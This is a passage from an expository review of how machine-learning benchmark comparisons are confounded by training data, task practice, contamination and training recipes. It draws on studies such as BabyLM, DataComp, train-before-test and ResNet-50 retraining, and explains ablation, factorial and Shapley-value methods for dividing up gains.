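The last comparison uses corpora of similar size, 158 GB and 160 GB, but different content. RoBERTa remained ahead on two of the smaller GLUE tasks, while XLNet led by 1.2 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 2.2 points on RACE, a set of English exams with long passages. Yang and colleagues suggest that the components XLNet borrowed from Transformer-XL may explain the larger gains on long texts. Their ablation on small models supports this. Adding those components to BERT's objective raised the SQuAD 2.0 score from 76.3 to 79.6, a larger gain than the further rise to 81.3 from switching to XLNet's objective.

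A similar dispute arose over ModernBERT, a faster successor to BERT released in 2024. Its developers reported better results than DeBERTaV3, a strong model from 2021, but did not disclose their training data. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) pretrained a French ModernBERT on the public corpus used for a French version of DeBERTaV3. The French ModernBERT came second to the French DeBERTaV3 on every task, scoring 83.28 against 84.82 on XNLI, a multilingual counterpart of MNLI, although it had gone through the corpus about three times and DeBERTaV3 only once. It still beat a French RoBERTa-type model and trained much faster than either.

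This result casts doubt on whether the architecture explains ModernBERT's reported lead, at least in French, but it doesn't establish that the data does. When Antoun and colleagues trained ModernBERT on a larger and more carefully filtered corpus, none of its scores rose by more than about 0.6 points. They suggest that the French benchmarks may be too easy for better data to make a visible difference.

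### Adversarial robustness and the extra-data flag

Some leaderboards, such as RobustBench, record the use of extra data. RobustBench ranks image classifiers by their resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to cause mistakes. Developers usually defend a classifier by including such images in its training data. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier gets right under a standard set of attacks, and clean accuracy is the share it gets right on ordinary images.

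*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reproduces the leading RobustBench entries of 2021 for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. One research group had entered two sizes of the same kind of network, WideResNet, both with and without external data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) gives these robust accuracies:

| | Without external data | With external data | Gain from data |
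|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.82% | 62.76% | 5.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.73 |
| Gain from the deeper network | 0.32 | 3.11 | |

Extra data helped far more than depth. It also increased the deeper network's advantage from almost nothing to three points. If the extra data weren't flagged, a reader might compare 65.87% with 56.82% and credit the network with the nine-point difference.

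Applying such a flag requires judgement. The leaderboard reproduced in *RobustBench* (2020) marks an entry as using no extra data, although it trained on additional synthetic images. This is reasonable if the image generator learned only from the benchmark's training set, since the synthetic images then contain no outside information. If the generator had learned from other photographs, the entry would be using outside data indirectly. A yes-or-no column can't show this difference, but RobustBench mentions the synthetic images in a note.

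Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, used RobustBench to measure what robustness costs in clean accuracy. The study covers 186 robust models in four tracks, or divisions with their own rules. For each robust model it calculates

Δ = clean accuracy of the robust model − accuracy of an ordinary model

where ordinary models, which Bunzel calls vanilla, have had no adversarial training. A value of −10 means that the robust model is 10 points less accurate on ordinary images. Because the answer depends on the choice of ordinary model, Bunzel reports several. One set comes from public leaderboards and includes the best entry, the median entry, and the median of the top ten, each calculated with and without entries that used extra data. Other references are the best model available in the year of the robust model's publication and a model with the same architecture. The table gives average gaps in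 percentage points:

| Track | Best, all entries | Best, no extra data | Median, all entries | Median, no extra data | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limited change per pixel | −12.0 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −11.2 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, limited total change | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −6.9 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | −29.5 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −23.4 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet | −17.9 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −9.4 | −8.5 |

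Removing the entries flagged as using extra data hardly changes the gaps, and the best entry stays the same, which is a reason to doubt the filter. On ImageNet, the best entry supposedly without extra data has an accuracy of 91.0%. Bunzel attributes this result to CoCa, a Google model pretrained on billions of images and captions from outside ImageNet, and acknowledges that the leaderboards' extra-data flag is imperfect. The columns therefore provide little evidence about how much extra data contributes to ordinary accuracy.

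Bunzel's filter removes ordinary models that used extra data but keeps robust models that did. These make up 26.5% of the first CIFAR-10 track and 23.7% of the CIFAR-100 track. This imbalance is small on ImageNet, where 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. A stricter comparison would train the robust and ordinary versions of each architecture on the same data.

Bunzel's comparison by architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, and it gives smaller gaps in every track. But 94 of its 184 matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a score for an ordinary model with the exact one. With exact matches only, the average CIFAR-100 gap shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points. If a robust model had extra data and its ordinary counterpart did not, the extra data may also have offset some of the accuracy lost to robustness.

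### Datasets that outsiders cannot use

A like-for-like comparison is possible only if both sides can obtain the data. Google has never released JFT, the image collection it used to compare Vision Transformers with ResNets, so nobody outside the company can repeat that comparison or test a new baseline on the same images. A university group with a better architecture can show its advantage on public data, but may never learn whether that advantage would hold on JFT.

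Language researchers had similar trouble even when papers named their sources. In *On the comparability of pre-trained language models*, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) checked whether outsiders could obtain the corpora used to train the leading models. BooksCorpus, which BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa used, was no longer available. Two of XLNet's corpora cost money, and its developers gave few details of how they had filtered their web text. Aßenmacher and Heumann conclude that one cannot fully separate the contributions of architecture, data and computing power to these models' scores. Many developers now keep their pretraining corpora secret, which also makes contamination hard to rule out.

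A public substitute for a private dataset controls for the quantity of training data if it is the same size, but its quality may still differ. Researchers outside OpenAI built OpenWebText to imitate WebText, the private corpus used to train GPT-2. Liu and colleagues collected 63 million news articles to match the size of other groups' private datasets.

### Contests that fix the data or the model

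Organisers can also limit everyone's data in advance. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, asks participants to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Its Strict track allows 100 million words and its Strict-Small track 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes a further limit on the total number of words a model is trained on, counting repeats, which is ten times the corpus limit. The organisers introduced it in 2025 after finding that entries with more computation scored higher.

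BabyLM limits how many words of text participants can use but lets them replace the official corpus with their own, so a better score can come from better text as well as from a better method. Participants may also use an external model from an approved list, but any text it writes for the new model counts towards the word limit. If the new model learns from the external model's output probabilities (distillation), the external model's own training words count too, which in practice excludes distillation from large models. An external model can still write text or grade answers without its own training data counting, so the limit doesn't cover everything that influences an entry.

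Under these limits, new methods have had trouble beating old ones. For *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, as a baseline. On the Strict track, its best version scored 63.0 on language tasks, against 58.4 for the best new entry. On Strict-Small, the best new entry led 58.3 to 57.3. The Strict track had only seven models from four participants, so its result is weak evidence that progress had stalled, but it does show that a baseline can remain competitive when newcomers can't add data. In a separate track, models that learned from a teacher's feedback scored at most 54.4.

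In 2026, entries on Strict-Small finished close together. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model led the public leaderboard on 8 September with 42.25 points, while the best entry from any other team had 41.80. An AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the leading model. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports a score of 37.38 for the official GPT-2 baseline. These scores are averages of nine measures and are not comparable with the 2025 figures above.

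The Qiushi team also compared its final training method with ordinary further training from the same starting model. Two runs of the new method scored 42.25 and 42.23, and two ordinary runs scored 42.09 and 42.12. On this evidence, the method added between 0.1 and 0.2 points, much less than the 0.45-point lead over the nearest competitor. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the new method also showed the model some additional inputs, which the team counted separately.

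DataComp instead fixes the model and lets the data vary. Participants choose examples from a shared pool of images and captions, and the organisers' software trains a standard version of CLIP on each selection. CLIP learns to match images with descriptions and can then classify images without further training. *NeuCLIP* (2025) lists 38 test tasks, 35 in classification and three in retrieving matching images or captions. Because everyone uses the same architecture and training recipe, a difference in scores supports a claim about the data.

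The best-known product of DataComp is DataComp-1B, a public dataset of about a billion image-caption pairs. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) reports that a CLIP model trained on it reaches 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 points more than OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is private. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) uses DataComp's design to test AI agents, which select the training examples, including for DataComp's smallest filtering track, but cannot change any training setting.

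Results from such contests hold for the fixed recipe and may not carry over to others. A small, carefully chosen dataset could suit a short training run but be too repetitive for a long one. An average can also hide losses on particular tasks. *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) describes an entry to DCVLR, a similar contest for models that reason about images. Fine-tuning the fixed model on 1,000 selected examples raised its accuracy from 56.8% to 74.5% on LiveXivTQA but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.2% on VMCBench and from 13.4% to 11.7% on OlympiadBench. These figures compare the model before and after fine-tuning. To judge the selection itself, the entrants also trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples and repeated that baseline five times.

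## When pretraining data cannot be removed or matched

Contests such as BabyLM and DataComp work because the organisers set the rules before anyone trains a model. Evaluators of current language models start after training is over, and they can rarely produce a score "without extra data". Most corpora are secret, so outsiders don't know what to remove. Retraining one company's model on another's corpus would cost far too much, although RoBERTa's developers could still do something similar in 2019. Evaluators can't leave out pretraining altogether either, because a language model can't understand the questions without it.

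### General data, task data and test items

An evaluator can still correct for some differences in data, but the correction depends on the kind of data:

- General data is more of everything, such as books, code and web pages. It improves a model at many tasks at once.
- Task data resembles the test but doesn't contain its questions. Thousands of other multiple-choice questions are task data for a multiple-choice exam.
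- Test items are the questions or answers themselves. Their presence in the training data is contamination.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call the use of task data "training on the test task" and don't consider it malpractice. They give several examples. Qwen's pretraining data included instruction data (requests paired with good responses). The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures based on benchmark results, which can favour task data even if nobody adds it on purpose.

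*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trains a small classifier to recognise the top 10%, and uses the classifier to filter the whole corpus. The benchmark then influences which documents are kept, even if none of them contain its questions.

Developers often look for contamination by searching their data for passages that also occur in a test, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that such searches miss paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. But developers who start from another company's model can't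 check the text it learned from, because they don't have it. Outsiders depend on disclosure, which *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) demands.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did better on the problems most similar to their pretraining data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorisation probably explains part of the difference, but the problems that appear most often online may also be the easiest.

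The problem has since reached the main coding benchmarks. OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its problems may have been in models' training data. In April, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it noted beside the SWE-Bench Pro score that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic disclosed in its release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some problems on three SWE-bench tests.

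Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish a second score on any cleaner subset of a benchmark, which amounts to reporting results with and without the suspect items. The subset should exclude every item flagged for any of the models, so that all models are scored on the same items. It would still contain any suspect items that the screens missed.

### Giving every model the same practice

If evaluators can't remove task data from the models that had it, they can give it to all the others. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried this on 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The two main benchmarks were MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematics word problems.

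A fair comparison also has to allow for the size of each training run. The researchers estimated the computation C used in pretraining as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, α is how quickly accuracy rises with computation, and c is the point below which models do no better than random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of the newer models at equal computation. The researchers chose that date because technical reports began to mention training on the test task around then. Moving it by a few months didn't change the findings.

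The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant. The older models improved much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar data.

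Even after this much fine-tuning, models with more pretraining computation still scored higher, and the equation fitted the scores better than before. The researchers also checked whether the procedure could remove an advantage they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on task data, compared them with the untouched originals, and then fine-tuned both groups with the full procedure.

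A further experiment helps to distinguish task practice from contamination. It used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions (unrelated to ARC Prize), and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Evaluators usually score both in "cloze" form, where the model isn't given a list of options and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability of continuing the question. In this form, newer and older models trained with equal computation scored within about a point of each other. When the researchers listed the options and had the models pick one, as in MMLU, the newer models led by more than 11 points.

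| Comparison | Gap before equal practice | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies and originals, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned copies and originals, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC-Challenge with listed options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag with listed options | 11.4 | 0.9 |

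The questions were the same in both forms, so memorised answers should have helped in both. The newer models were apparently just better at multiple choice. When the researchers switched MMLU from multiple choice to cloze form, the newer models' lead nearly disappeared.

Giving the models equal practice also changed the comparison between families. Qwen 1.5 had looked better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models had done no better than chance, but after equal practice all three followed much the same curve of accuracy against pretraining computation. By the researchers' measure, progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of pretraining computation shrank to about a sixth of what it had seemed. The newer models could still be better to use. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B after similar pretraining computation, and it takes much less computation to run because it is much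 smaller.

The procedure equalises only practice at the task. It handles general data through the estimate of computation, which counts junk and good text equally and requires developers to disclose how many tokens they used. It also doesn't remove contamination, because if one model has memorised the test answers, practice on other questions won't give the other models the same advantage.

### What rankings can still show

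Hardt, who worked on that study, thinks a benchmark's lasting product is its ranking of models, not their scores. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers today's benchmarks broken but fixable, and that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes the mistake as putting test sets on the internet when statisticians advised locking them away. Image-recognition rankings held up anyway, both in the ImageNot experiment and on CIFAR-10, where popular models ranked in largely the same order as on ImageNet.

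For language models, Hardt's essay proposes to even out differences in preparation by giving every model the same fine-tuning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether this adjustment makes rankings agree. They took 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that came with training data. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked the models on each benchmark before and after. To compare two rankings they used Kendall's τ:

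τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 without fine-tuning and 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order without fine-tuning and about 88% with it. τ rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, which one would expect to agree anyway, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

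The study has some evidence that these rankings don't agree merely because the fine-tuning was so similar. The researchers also ranked the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, using only text from 2025, which was newer than any of the models. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning well, with an average τ of 0.78, compared with only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

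Still, rankings can agree without being informative. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and rankings that mostly sort models by size will agree with each other. A single factor correlated with pretraining computation accounted for 86% of the variation in the adjusted scores. The averages don't show how well the method separates models of similar size, which are the ones buyers usually choose between. The researchers also dropped six benchmarks after anomalies such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with fine-tuning, so the results apply to benchmarks on which fine-tuning works.

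If the adjusted rankings hold up, they would also ease Hardt's concern about leaderboards that average many tasks. Such a leaderboard resembles an election, with tasks as the voters. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* warns that the result becomes more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more diverse, so adding a few weak models can reorder the top ones. Such changes have less effect on the ranking when most tasks rank the models alike.

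### Benchmarks without training data

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, so an evaluator has to find training data elsewhere, and the choice can affect scores substantially. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

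Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model is first trained on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn the expected format. It then answers each test question many times, without access to the correct answers, and gets a reward whenever an answer matches its most common answer to that question. When Wang and Heckel trained on only one half of MATH500, scores on that half and the other half were nearly the same.

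They applied this to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average, though some of that gap may be due to different test conditions because the scores came from different papers. After all the models received the same practice, the lead almost vanished. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model's answers, kept a clear advantage. The adjustment can therefore fail to remove the effect of data that reaches a model indirectly through a teacher model.

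All of these procedures require access to the model's weights or a provider that allows fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues blame the providers who don't allow it, but someone comparing the leading commercial models may still be unable to use these procedures.

### New questions, private questions and flags

Evaluators of closed models can at least control the test questions. LiveCodeBench records the publication date of each programming problem, so an evaluator can test a model only on problems published after its training ended. This rules out memorised answers if the developer reports the correct training cutoff and the problems aren't copies of older ones. It doesn't control for task-specific training, since the model may have been trained on thousands of older problems from the same contests. Comparing two models with different cutoffs also requires problems newer than both, and each new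 release reduces the number available.

Test questions stay useful longer when they are private, like the puzzles ARC Prize keeps secret. But scores can still leak information about a secret test if developers submit many versions of a system and keep whichever does best. Privacy also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal test Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and no details of the test's contents, so outsiders can't judge how closely the training resembled the test.

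Some leaderboards flag the use of a benchmark's own data instead. MTEB tests embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for purposes such as search. In 2025, its leaderboard showed a "zero-shot" percentage for each model, the share of the benchmark's tasks whose datasets the model had not trained on. A model trained on the datasets of 4 out of 40 tasks would get 90%. (Elsewhere, "zero-shot" often means that the prompt contains no worked examples.) A low percentage means that the score may not carry over to a user's own documents. It isn't evidence of cheating, because training on a task's training set is usually allowed.

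GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for forecasting models, had a yes-or-no column for leakage of test data. Its entries relied largely on what developers declared and did not cover data that was only similar to the test data. A model could have trained on none of the test series and still have learned from a neighbouring city's electricity demand on the same days.

### Preparation as a legitimate skill

A developer may object that preparing a model for a task is part of making a good model, so adjusting for that preparation penalises good work. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues partly agree. They compare such preparation to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

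The analogy also supports the objection, since those runners really were faster in Mexico City. Similarly, a model that has practised a task really is better at it, and someone who wants to use it today should look at the unadjusted score. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, recommends direct leaderboards for that purpose and adjusted rankings for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data. Few users will train a base model with reinforcement learning before using it, so for most the 27-point lead of the fine-tuned mathematics models was mostly real.

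But the preparation has to be for a task the user cares about. MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, but the newer models' advantage on it came largely from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, which is of little use outside exams.

Equal practice would also be the wrong test for some methods. If a paper proposes a better way to select pretraining documents for a given task, fine-tuning every model on that task could erase the effect being studied. The researchers should instead compare the selections under the same training, as with any new dataset, and include benchmarks that weren't used to make the selections. This objection to equal practice is weakest when a company credits a high score to a new architecture or more efficient pretraining. The score can't rule out that a rival with the older design would have done just as well after the same practice.

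## Training recipes, and how to divide a gain between architecture and additions

Training recipes raise the same doubt as practice on a task, which is that the older design might have done just as well with the newer recipe. Researchers can test this more easily for recipes than for pretraining data, because many recipes are public and a university group can often afford to retrain the baseline. In several fields, retraining older designs with newer recipes has removed much of the newer designs' lead.

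### An old network with a new recipe

In the best-known test, Wightman and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 2021. The original training recipe had given 75.3% accuracy. Their best recipe gave 80.4%, with no extra data and the same test resolution. The architecture was the 2015 original, apart from a slight adjustment that PyTorch's standard version already included.

| Recipe | Passes through the training set | ResNet-50 accuracy |
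|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch library | 90 | 76.1% |
| FixRes | 120 | 77.0% |
| DeiT | 300 | 78.4% |
| FAMS | 400 | 79.5% |
| A3 (new) | 100 | 78.1% |
| A2 (new) | 300 | 79.8% |
| A1 (new) | 600 | 80.4% |

The new recipes blend pairs of training images or paste part of one image into another. They also change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, from the usual cross-entropy to binary cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the category probabilities must sum to 1, so a higher probability for one category leaves less for the others. Binary cross-entropy treats each category as a separate yes-or-no decision, so a blend of a cat and a dog can count fully as both.

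Longer training explains part of the gain, since A1 takes 110 hours on four graphics processors. But A3, which takes only 15 hours, still scores 2.8 points more than the original recipe, with barely more passes over the data and smaller training images. The 80.4% is slightly high for A1, which averaged 80.24% over ten runs.

Any architecture that researchers had compared with the old ResNet-50 figure may therefore have received credit for its recipe. Wightman and colleagues also trained other architectures with the new recipes, without adapting the settings:

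| Architecture | Earlier result | With A1 | With A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3% | 80.7% | 80.2% |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 80.4% | 79.8% |

ResNet-50-D makes small changes to ResNet-50's layers. It leads ResNet-50 by 3.2 points in the earlier results, but by only 0.3 or 0.4 points when both use the same recipe. SE-ResNet-50 loses its lead with the A1 recipe and keeps half of it with A2. EfficientNet, a family of networks from 2019, is a similar case. According to *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), its developers presented it as a better architecture, but a later study traced its gains largely to an improved training procedure.

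In the last two rows of the table, however, the new recipes did not improve EfficientNet-B0 and made ViT-B, a Vision Transformer, worse. Wightman and colleagues designed the recipes for ResNet-50, so retraining every model with one good recipe is not enough to find out what an architecture contributes.

### Removing one component

The commonest tool for dividing up a gain is the ablation. If v(S) is the score of a system with the set of components S, the ablation effect of component i is

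v(all components) − v(all components except i)

In one of Wightman and colleagues' ablations, replacing the new loss in A2 with ordinary cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 79.85% to 79.18%, a drop of 0.67 points. But they had chosen the other settings with the new loss in place. With a higher weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, cross-entropy reached 79.31%, reducing the drop to 0.54 points. An ablation without retuning tends to overstate the value of the removed component, because the rest of the system was tuned to work with it. Wightman and colleagues regard the optimizer as especially hard to ablate for this reason.

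An ablation can still be decisive when the component turns out to do nothing. Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *nnU-Net Revisited*, give an example from medical imaging, where segmentation networks mark the organs and tumours in a three-dimensional scan. U-Mamba adds Mamba layers, which process long sequences efficiently, to the U-Net, the field's standard convolutional network. Its developers reported better results than earlier networks, but they had also given their U-Net residual connections, which let information skip layers. Isensee and colleagues ran the ablation missing from the original paper, with the Mamba layers switched off and everything else the same. The scores below are averages, calculated from their results on six datasets, of the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct region and has a maximum of 100:

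| Network | Average Dice score |
|---|---|
| Original nnU-Net | 86.77 |
| U-Mamba, Mamba layers in the middle of the network | 87.05 |
| Same network, Mamba layers off | 87.07 |

The small gain over nnU-Net remained without the Mamba layers. A second version of U-Mamba, with Mamba layers throughout the first half of the network, averaged 86.59, below the original nnU-Net.

Verma requires a matched ablation for a claim about one part of an architecture, and switching off the Mamba layers comes close to that. Verma ranks comparisons between models that match only in size, training and tokenizer as weaker evidence.

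Ablations are less informative when components overlap. If two kinds of augmentation each fix the same weakness, removing either one doesn't lower the score, because the other still works. A reader might conclude that both are useless, even though removing both would lower the score. For the same reason, the components' individual ablation effects generally don't add up to the total gain.

### Adding components in sequence

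Many papers instead start from a plain system and add one component at a time, as in the division of RoBERTa's gain into recipe, data and longer training. The individual gains always add up to the total, but the size of each depends on the order in which the components are added.

Four of Wightman and colleagues' runs show how much. They differ in the loss and in repeated augmentation, which puts several altered copies of the same image into one training batch:

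| | Without repeated augmentation | With repeated augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.62% | 79.23% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 79.58% | 79.73% |

The total gain from the top left to the bottom right is 1.11 points, and there are two ways to get there:

- Augmentation first: 0.61 for augmentation, then 0.50 for the loss
- Loss first: 0.96 for the loss, then 0.15 for augmentation

Repeated augmentation adds 0.61 points to the plain recipe but only 0.15 to a recipe with a changed loss. A table of successive additions shows only one of these gains, and which one depends on the order the researchers choose.

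Differences this small may be partly due to chance. Each score comes from a single run, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1. In four further runs with slightly lower weight decay, the pattern reversed. Repeated augmentation added 0.18 points before the change of loss and 0.28 after.

### Crossing every architecture with every recipe

A factorial design avoids the problem of order by testing every combination. Wightman and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small Vision Transformer with about as many parameters. They put significant effort into finding the best training recipe for each network, with 300 passes through the data and the same batch size for both. The best recipes they found were A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S. They then trained each network with the other's recipe as well.

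| | Recipe A2 | Recipe T2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| DeiT-S's lead | −0.3 | +1.2 |

The interaction is the difference between the two leads. Calculating it from the effect of the recipes gives the same answer, because T2 raises DeiT-S by 0.8 points and lowers ResNet-50 by 0.7. The table supports four different claims:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Claim it supports |
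|---|---|---|---|
| Lead with A2 | 79.6 − 79.9 | −0.3 | ResNet-50 is slightly better for someone who trains with A2 |
| Lead with T2 | 80.4 − 79.2 | +1.2 | DeiT-S is better for someone who trains with T2 |
| Interaction | 1.2 − (−0.3) | 1.5 | The value of the architecture depends on the recipe |
| Best against best | 80.4 − 79.9 | +0.5 | DeiT-S does better when each network has a recipe tuned for it |

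The interaction is larger than either lead, so no single number describes the effect of the architecture. Testing both networks only with A2 would be a like-for-like comparison, and so would testing both only with T2, but the two comparisons would have different winners.

The best-against-best lead, which compares each architecture using the best recipe found for it, comes closest to what people usually mean when they call one architecture better than another. It isn't strictly a method claim, because the recipes differ too, although the tuning effort is roughly equal. It also applies only to training runs of this length.

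Chance could explain the smallest of these numbers. If DeiT-S varies between runs as much as ResNet-50 does, a lead of 0.3 points is only about two standard deviations from zero, but an interaction of 1.5 points is far too large to be chance. The results also depend on the test images. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S led with both recipes, by 0.2 points with A2 and 1.3 with T2. With A1, the longer recipe that Wightman and colleagues also designed for ResNet-50, DeiT-S led by 0.2 points even on the original images.

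### Averaging over every order

Readers often want one number per component all the same. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, averages a component's contribution over every order in which one could add the components. With k components,

φᵢ = (1/k!) · Σ [v(components before i, plus i) − v(components before i)]

where the sum runs over all k! orders. In the earlier example, the new loss gets (0.96 + 0.50)/2 = 0.73 points and repeated augmentation gets (0.61 + 0.15)/2 = 0.38. The shares add up to the total of 1.11, and nobody has to choose an order.

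The calculation requires a score for every subset of the components, or 1,024 scores for ten components. Researchers can instead sample some of the orders at random.

A more serious drawback is that averaging can hide the interaction. Going from ResNet-50 with A2 to DeiT-S with T2 raises accuracy by 0.5 points. The architecture's Shapley value is (−0.3 + 1.2)/2 = 0.45, and the recipe's is (−0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.05. A reader who saw only these values would conclude that the recipe hardly matters, even though it decides which network scores higher. With two components, it is better to print all four scores. Shapley values are more useful when there are too many components to print every score, but the largest interactions should still be mentioned.

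### The same recipe or equal tuning effort

A shared recipe tends to favour whatever its developers tuned it on. Dahl and colleagues remark that nobody should be surprised if Adam, the most popular family of optimizers, works well on architectures that people built while training with Adam.

One of their experiments shows how a missing ingredient can distort a comparison. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with two optimizers, Nesterov and AdamW, and then changed the stride (how far the filters move at each step) in its last block.

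| Optimizer | Error, standard network | Error, modified network |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| AdamW | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Nesterov with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Someone who trained both networks with plain Nesterov would conclude that the modification badly hurt performance. With warm-up, which starts with small updates and gradually increases them, the two networks perform equally well.

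The alternative is to tune each system separately with the same effort. The lead of a new architecture is then

max f(A_new, T) − max f(A_old, T)

where each maximum covers the recipes T that researchers can try within a fixed budget. Wightman and colleagues consider the best possible recipe for each architecture the ideal, and unattainable in practice. For most claims that one architecture or optimizer is better than another, equal effort is the fairer standard. A shared recipe is right for a developer who already has one and doesn't intend to change it.

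Equal effort is hard to define, though, because both the number of settings tried and the range they come from matter. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW over a narrow range of settings and a broad one that contained it. Both ranges seemed reasonable beforehand. With 20 trials each, the typical error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet was 23.3% for the narrow range and 24.3% for the broad one. For a Vision Transformer, the errors were 22.0% and 23.6%. These gaps are as large as many published improvements, even though the optimizer was the same.

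The size of the budget also affects the result. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting every number separately. They tried 23 settings per optimizer on each of four small tasks. With the best settings, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on the two language tasks with equal training time.

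Akhtar and colleagues then simulated a researcher who can afford fewer trials. The table shows how much worse the best setting found would be, on average, than the best of all 23:

| Settings tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

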